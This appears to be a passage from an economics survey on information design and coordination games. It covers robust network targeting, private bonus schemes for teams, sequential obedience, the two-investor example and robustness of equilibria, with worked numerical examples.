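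If such friends always went together instead, the same data would imply that a friend's company raises the chance of going from 25 to 52 per cent, rather than from 30 to 60. A researcher who does not want to assume either can report that the effect is between 27 and 30 points. The range is wider when people depend on each other more. If company really raised the chance from 20 to 80 per cent and the friends still stayed at home when unsure, the range would be 44 to 60 points.

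*Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (Wang, 2024) gives a method for choosing whom to treat in a network when nobody knows which equilibrium will follow. The method chooses the people whose treatment gives the best result in the worst equilibrium. In the earlier example with Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan, a planner who expects the largest equilibrium has no reason to pay anyone, but one who worries about the smallest should pay either Cat or Dan to join.

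A large network has too many possible combinations of people to check them all, so Wang's method picks one person at a time, choosing whoever adds the most. This can miss people whose treatment works only in combination with others', and Wang derives a limit on the resulting loss.

Wang applied the method to data on the take-up of small loans in 43 Indian villages and found complementarity in only 16 of them. In those 16, the estimated benefit was on average 116 per cent higher with the households Wang chose than with those the lender had chosen. Even the worst equilibrium under Wang's choice was better than the best one under the lender's. Wang estimated these gains from the model, without a trial in the villages.

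Garg's 2025 study of Indian industrial zones dealt with the same uncertainty in another way, by computing every equilibrium for each region.

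## From 2020: Choosing what participants know

The protest experiments changed who marched by telling people about others' plans. An employer, a regulator or a central bank can also influence participation by deciding who learns what before everyone chooses, which economists call information design. When people want to join only if others do, a policy that works in one equilibrium may fail in another. Segal's principal, who used payments, faced the same problem. Since 2020 economists have worked out how much a designer can achieve if people always play the equilibrium that is worst for the designer.

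### Bonuses that colleagues cannot see

Winter's employer pays Eva 8, Finn 4 and Gita 2, and all three know who gets what. Eva's bonus is high because she has to be willing to work even if both colleagues shirk. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, asked what the employer should do if it can make each offer in private and so hide who ranks first.

1. The employer draws a whole number at random from 0 to 99.
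2. It puts the three members in a random order.
3. It adds 1 to the number for the first member, 2 for the second and 3 for the third, and gives each member a ticket with the result.
4. It offers each member a bonus that depends on the ticket. The members know the procedure but see only their own ticket and bonus.

A member with ticket 1 must be first. The employer pays this member 8, which makes working worthwhile whatever the others do. A member with ticket 2 is equally likely to be first or second, and if second, the colleague in front has ticket 1 and is sure to work. Effort therefore adds either 1/8 or 1/4 to the chance of success, 3/16 on average, and a bonus of 5.33 is enough. A member with ticket 3 could be first, second or third, and any colleague in front has ticket 1 or 2 and will work. Effort now adds

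(1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2)/3 = 7/24

on average, so a bonus of 24/7, about 3.43, is enough. The same calculation applies to ticket 4, then to ticket 5, and so on up to ticket 100. (Members with tickets 101 and 102 know that they aren't first, and need only 2.67 and 2.)

If the employer adds a tiny amount to each bonus, the only equilibrium is for everybody to work. The three bonuses total 10.34 on average, compared with 14 when bonuses are public. The average falls to almost exactly 10.29, or 3 × 24/7, if the employer draws from a much longer range of numbers.

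The employer can't bring the total of the bonuses below 10.29, and Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022), in *On the Joint Design of Information and Transfers*, give a short argument for why. Let x be the average amount that a member's effort adds to the chance of success, given the places that member might have in the order. The member needs a bonus of at least 1/x. In any order, the three efforts together raise the chance of success from 1/8 to 1, so the three values of x add up to 7/8. The sum of their reciprocals is smallest when they are equal, at 7/24 each. Making Gita more confident of being last would save little, because her bonus would already be low, and it would make somebody else more worried about being first, which is expensive to offset.

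Identical workers therefore get identical bonuses, and Winter's argument for treating them unequally holds only when bonuses are public. A bonus of 3.43 was also enough if the team members reasoned like players in a global game. Here the employer doesn't have to rely on that, because the tickets make each place equally likely.

When bonuses are private, small differences between workers have small effects. Suppose a neglected task succeeds half the time in a team of two, and working costs one member 1 and the other 1.1. The cheapest public bonuses are 4 and 2.20 respectively, while the cheapest private ones are about 2.73 and 2.87. Halac and colleagues show that hiding the ranking saves the employer money unless the workers' costs are far apart. In this team, the employer would prefer an open ranking only if one cost were at least four times the other.

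The scheme fails if workers can prove to one another what their contracts say. Halac and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which every worker reveals their contract, because the others would assume the worst about anyone who kept quiet. The employer then does no better than with public bonuses. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why many American firms forbid or discourage employees from discussing pay. Eva, Finn and Gita would have a reason to ignore such a rule, since together they get about 3.7 less when their bonuses are private.

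### Sequential obedience

Under Winter's ranking, the employer has to satisfy each member at a known place in the queue. When members don't know their places, the employer has to satisfy them only on average, a weaker requirement called sequential obedience. Oyama and Takahashi used it in 2020 for games in which everybody knows the payoffs. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020) built a general theory on it in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, published in a journal in 2024.

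Suppose the aim is for everybody to join. Let ρ(γ) be the probability of drawing the order γ, and let D_i(γ) be player i's gain from joining when only the players ahead of i in that order join. Sequential obedience holds if we can choose the probabilities so that, for every player i,

Σ ρ(γ) D_i(γ) > 0,

where the sum runs over all orders. If the players are identical, it is best to make all orders equally likely, and the condition becomes D(0) + D(1) + … + D(n − 1) > 0. In the rising profile this sum is 1, so each player gains 0.25 on average. Information alone can then bring in all four players without any payment, provided that there is a small chance of circumstances in which joining pays whatever the others do.

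In the general version, payoffs also depend on a state of the world, which the designer observes and the players don't. The designer may use different orders in different states, and may leave some players out of an order and advise them not to join. Each player who is sometimes advised to join must gain from joining when only the players ahead of them join, on average over all the states and positions in which they might get that advice. Ordinary obedience is easier to satisfy because it assumes that everybody else follows the advice.

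Morris and colleagues prove that if players always play the smallest equilibrium, a designer can bring about only outcomes that satisfy both kinds of obedience. They also prove that the designer can bring about any such outcome if, in some state, joining is worthwhile whatever others do and everybody sometimes joins.

The proof that sequential obedience is necessary starts with nobody joining and builds up to the smallest equilibrium. Under any arrangement of private signals, the players reconsider in turn, and each decides to join after every signal at which joining is strictly better, given what the others have decided so far. Each combination of signals thus produces an order in which players join. At every signal where a player joined, that player expected to gain even if only the earlier players joined. The average of these gains is also positive, so the orders satisfy sequential obedience.

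The proof of the converse builds signals from a random order that satisfies the condition. Each player's signal is a common random number plus the player's place in the order, like the numbers on Eva's, Finn's and Gita's tickets. The players with the lowest numbers join because they think it very likely that joining is worthwhile whatever the others do. The others then join one number at a time.

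### Two investors

The main example in Morris and colleagues has two investors, whom we can call Kim and Leo. Investing costs Kim 7 and Leo 8. Anyone who invests gets 9 if the state is good, which happens half the time, plus 3 if the other invests too. Staying out gives 0.

| Gain from investing | Bad state, other stays out | Bad state, other invests | Good state, other stays out | Good state, other invests |
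|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | −7 | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| Leo | −8 | −5 | 1 | 4 |

The designer wants as many investments as possible. If it reveals nothing, nobody invests, because Leo would lose 0.5 on average even if Kim invested, and Kim would lose 2.5 by investing alone. If it always reveals the state, both invest in the good state and neither invests in the bad state, so there is one investment on average.

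A designer who can pick the equilibrium does much better. The designer always advises Kim to invest, and advises Leo to invest whenever the state is good and in 80 per cent of bad cases. When Leo gets this advice, the state is good with probability 5/9, so if Kim invests, he gains 5/9 × 4 − 4/9 × 5 = 0 by investing and is just willing to do so. On average, Kim gains 0.2 and there are 1.9 investments. But nobody investing is also an equilibrium, because Kim would lose 2.5 by investing if Leo stayed out, and Leo would lose 3 by following the advice if Kim stayed out.

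If the players always play the worst equilibrium, the designer can get arbitrarily close to 1.5. It aims to have both Kim and Leo invest whenever the state is good and in half of the bad cases. When they are meant to invest, the state is good with probability 2/3. Kim then loses 1 by investing alone and gains 2 if Leo invests too, while Leo loses 2 alone and gains 1 with Kim. A public announcement would leave two equilibria, one where both invest and one where neither does.

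If Kim comes first in the order two times out of three, and she counts on Leo only when he is ahead of her, her expected gain is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0. By the same reasoning, Leo's is 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0. If the designer brings them in slightly less often when the state is bad, both gains become positive and sequential obedience holds.

### How investment spreads through private signals

Suppose the designer has both invest in only 40 per cent of bad cases. With the same random order, Kim and Leo each gain 0.43 on average. In the other bad cases, the designer tells both to stay out. In good cases and the 40 per cent of bad cases, it draws a starting number, then sends the next number to whoever is first in the order and the number after that to the other. On rare occasions when the state is good, it sends both the number 1 instead, though a starting number of 0 is much rarer.

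1. An investor who sees the number 1 is almost certain that the state is good, and invests whatever the other does.
2. If Kim sees the number 2, Leo has the number 1 with a probability of about one third and the number 3 otherwise. Even if she counts on him only when he has the number 1, she gains 0.43, so she invests. Leo reasons in the same way when he sees the number 2, except that Kim has the number 1 about two times out of three.
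3. An investor who sees the number 3 can now count on anyone with the number 2, and so on without end.

Everyone who receives a number therefore invests, and there are 1.4 investments on average. Beyond the first few numbers, people learn almost nothing about the state or the order from the number they receive. It matters only because it links them to someone with a slightly lower number. The idea goes back to Rubinstein's "electronic mail game" of 1989.

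| What the designer does | Equilibrium | Average number of investments |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | The only one | 0 |
| Reveals the state | The only one | 1 |
| Makes the best public announcement | Worst | 1.29 |
| Sends the best private signals | Worst | 1.5 |
| Gives the best private advice | Best | 1.9 |

The best public announcement gets only 1.29 because it has to make Kim willing to invest alone. Kim will do so only if the state is good with probability at least 7/9, so the designer can get both to invest in only two of every seven bad cases.

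A designer needs none of this when one person's participation discourages others. Tomala, Scarsini and Koessler show in *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* that direct recommendations can be enough to guarantee the intended outcome in large congestion games and similar settings. Similarly, ruling out other equilibria cost the principal in the falling profile nothing extra.

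### Why both invest or neither does

A designer who can choose the equilibrium treats Kim and Leo differently, because Kim is keener and will invest without Leo in some bad cases. A designer who has to plan for the worst equilibrium always brings in both or neither, although their costs differ.

The potential function explains why. In the bad state, the potential is −7 if only Kim invests, −8 if only Leo does and −12 if both do. The corresponding values in the good state are 2, 1 and 6. When players join one by one, their gains add up to the potential of the final group, whatever the order. Sequential obedience makes each player's average gain positive, so the average potential is positive too.

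The expected loss of potential in the bad state can be at most the expected gain in the good state. The good state occurs half the time, so it contributes at most half of 6, which is 3. In the bad state, each investment lowers the potential by 7 or 8 if it is the only one, but by 6 if both invest. The 3 therefore allows the most investment when both invest, which adds half an investment on average. The good state adds an average of one, for a total of 1.5.

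Morris and colleagues call the potential convex if its value when only one group joins is never more than that group's proportional share of its value when everybody joins. Here, the potential when one investor invests alone must be at most half the potential when both invest. This holds as long as the two investors' costs differ by no more than 3, which is what each gains from the other's investment. When players are identical, complementarity is enough to make the potential convex.

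If investing instead costs Kim 4 and Leo 8.5, Kim gains 0.5 on average even when she invests alone and has no information. The designer should let her always invest, and get Leo to invest whenever the state is good and in 64 per cent of bad cases. This gives 1.82 investments on average. Requiring both or neither to invest would give at most 1.64, because Kim would have to stay out whenever Leo did.

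If the potential is convex and the designer does not put too much weight on partial participation, the best policy for many players and states is for everybody to join in every state where full participation has a positive potential, and in as many other states as the budget allows. The designer adds these other states starting with those where full participation uses up the least potential per unit of benefit.

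### When the analyst's model is slightly wrong

Sequential obedience also helps an economist who models a game with known payoffs but suspects that the real players have slightly different information. In 1997 Kajii and Morris called an equilibrium robust if every game whose payoffs are almost certainly the ones the economist assumed has an equilibrium where people almost always behave as they do in the original one.

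In games with complementarity, nobody joining fails this test exactly when the average gain from joining is zero or more under some random order. Rare signals could then set off a chain like the one between Kim and Leo. If we add θ to every gain in the rising profile, nobody joining is robust when θ is below −0.25, and everybody joining is robust when θ is above it. The global game has the same threshold, but it assumes one kind of private error, whereas this result covers every small change in what players know. In 2020, Oyama and Takahashi found the exact condition for players with different payoffs, using a generalised potential function.

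In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Ui (2026) extend the idea to models in which the players are already uncertain about the state. They begin with two players who each choose between two actions. In one state both get 1 if their choices match, and in the other both get 1 if their choices differ. The states are equally likely and neither player knows which has occurred, so each expects ½ whatever they do.

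In a nearby game, each player's signal reveals almost nothing about the state by itself, but the two signals are linked in a way that depends on the state. In the only equilibrium, the players match in the first state and differ in the second, so both get 1 almost all the time. An economist who left out such links would miss this outcome, and none of the original model's equilibria is robust.

Complementarity removes this difficulty in many games. Morris and Ui prove that if a game with complementarity has a potential function and only one equilibrium maximises its expected value, that equilibrium is robust. They apply this to a two-player global game in which a player's best action always depends on what the other player does. The usual step-by-step elimination cannot start in this game, but the players still choose the risk-dominant action in the robust equilibrium.

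### Simpler signals for large populations

Numbered tickets would be awkward in a population of thousands. In a companion note, *Implementation via Information Design Using Global Games*, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) show that a public announcement followed by ordinary noisy signals can achieve the same result in a very large population with identical payoffs.

Suppose a person gains θ + l − 1 by investing when a share l of the others invest, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1.5. The designer first announces whether θ is above some cut-off. If it is, the designer draws a number that is very high only if θ is high enough to make investing worthwhile whatever the others do. Otherwise the number gives no further information about θ. Each person sees the number with a small private error. People who see a very high number invest whatever they expect others to do, which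 makes investing worthwhile for people who see slightly lower numbers, and so on down, as in a global game.

The cut-off can be as low as the value above which θ averages ½. At that average, someone who thinks every share of investors is equally likely is just willing to invest. In this example the lowest cut-off is −0.5.

| What people learn about θ | Equilibrium | Share of cases in which everybody invests |
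|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Worst | 0% |
| Its exact value | Worst | 20% |
| A private signal with a small error | The only one | 40% |
| Its exact value | Best | 60% |
| The designer's announcement and noisy signals | Worst | 80% |
| Nothing | Best | 100% |

When θ is between −0.5 and 0, people invest although each loses, even when everybody invests. They accept this because they can't tell these cases from the better ones.

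A central bank could use such a policy against the currency attack described earlier, which costs a speculator 1 and pays 5 if the currency falls. With small private errors, the currency survived if θ was above 0.8. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.2, the announcement and noisy signals protect the currency whenever θ is above about 0.45. Li, Song and Zhao found the same best outcome for such attacks using a more complicated set of signals.

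### News that the designer holds in reserve

In these designs people choose only once, and the designer does worse than if it could pick the equilibrium. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2023), in *Informational Puts*, find that this gap disappears if people can revise their choices over time and the designer can keep releasing public news.

In their model, a large population of identical people can switch actions only at random moments. The designer stays silent while enough people choose the action it wants. If participation falls too far below a target, the designer releases news that will probably make people slightly more confident that the state is good, but has a small chance of making them noticeably less confident. For example, the news could raise their confidence from 60 to 61 per cent with probability 95 per cent, and otherwise lower it to 41 per cent. The average is still 60 per cent,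 as it has to be if the news is honest.

Anyone who chooses today is stuck with the choice for a while, so they care about what others will do later. Suppose confidence is just below the level at which joining is worthwhile whatever the others do. If people stopped joining, a little news from the designer would probably push confidence past that level, and everybody who got the chance would then join. Foreseeing this, people join straight away. Joining is therefore the only sensible choice at a slightly lower level of confidence too, and repeating the argument from there shows that the only outcome is the highest participation possible in any equilibrium. With a very large population the designer never has to release any news, though with a finite one the designer occasionally does.

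The name refers to the belief that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, will step in to stop a market slump, much as a put option protects an investor. Koh and colleagues also show that the designer has essentially no reason to abandon the policy when participation falls, so people can believe in it. Many threats and promises are harder to believe, such as deposit insurance that a government can't afford to honour. But the designer must be able to watch participation closely and always have a little more news to give.

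### Finding the best policy

With ten players there are 9,864,101 possible orders for each state, including those that leave some players out. Farhadi and Chli (2026), in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, avoid searching through them when the players have the same gains and the potential is convex. Their method scores each state by dividing the potential of full participation by the designer's benefit from it, then sorts the states by score and finds the cut-off at which the budget runs out. This is essentially the rule that Morris and colleagues had derived, implemented as a fast procedure whose running time does not grow with the number of players.

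In one example, ten firms decide whether to adopt a technology, and the state is a readiness score between 0.01 and 1. A designer who expects the best equilibrium recommends adoption when readiness is above 0.28, but in the worst equilibrium no firm follows that recommendation. The policy that guards against the worst equilibrium recommends adoption when readiness is above about 0.56.

In another example, three people decide whether to be vaccinated, and the best policy recommends vaccination to everyone when the disease is widespread and in 68 per cent of the other cases. Farhadi and Chli show that making this recommendation publicly fails, since nobody wants to be the only one vaccinated. They propose sending private invitations in a random order. But if an invitation goes to everybody or to nobody, its recipients learn as much as they would from a public announcement. To rule out the equilibrium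 in which nobody is vaccinated, the health authority would also need something like the numbers that Kim and Leo receive.

### Secrecy, precision and trust

The designer can allow for small mistakes about Kim's and Leo's costs with only a small loss of investment. The policy that gets 1.5 investments from them leaves both indifferent about investing, so a small mistake could make it fail. If the designer wants the policy to work even when both costs are 0.5 higher than it thinks, it has to bring them in for only 38 per cent of bad cases instead of 50, which lowers the average number of investments from 1.5 to 1.38.

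The long chain of reasoning may not matter much either. In principle, a team member with ticket 60 has to think through dozens of steps, but someone who assumes that each place in the order is equally likely reaches the same decision. That assumption is correct for the tickets. In the experiment by Heinemann and colleagues, people with noisy private signals also behaved much as the theory predicts, though nobody chose those signals to influence them.

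Secrecy is harder to guarantee. Morris and colleagues prove that a designer who has to plan for players sharing their signals in the way that is worst for the designer can do no better than a public announcement. This lowers investments from 1.5 to 1.29 for Kim and Leo, and Winter's employer, who has to use open contracts, pays 14 instead of 10.3. Colleagues who eat lunch together may well compare bonuses, but the depositors of a large bank can't all compare what they know.

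The designer also has to keep its word. Once it knows that the state is bad, it would like to send Kim and Leo numbers every time. If they suspected this, they would learn nothing about the state from the numbers, and neither would invest. The employer might similarly be tempted to give all three team members ticket 102, so that each believed they were last, and pay them only 2 each. They couldn't detect this, because nobody sees the other tickets. An employer that wanted its workers to trust the draw would probably need an outsider to run it.

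Even an honest designer may not act in the participants' interests. If Kim and Leo always knew the state, they would gain 2.5 and 2 on average. Under the policy that produces an average of 1.5 investments, they gain 1.5 and 0.75, because they both invest and lose money in half of the bad cases.
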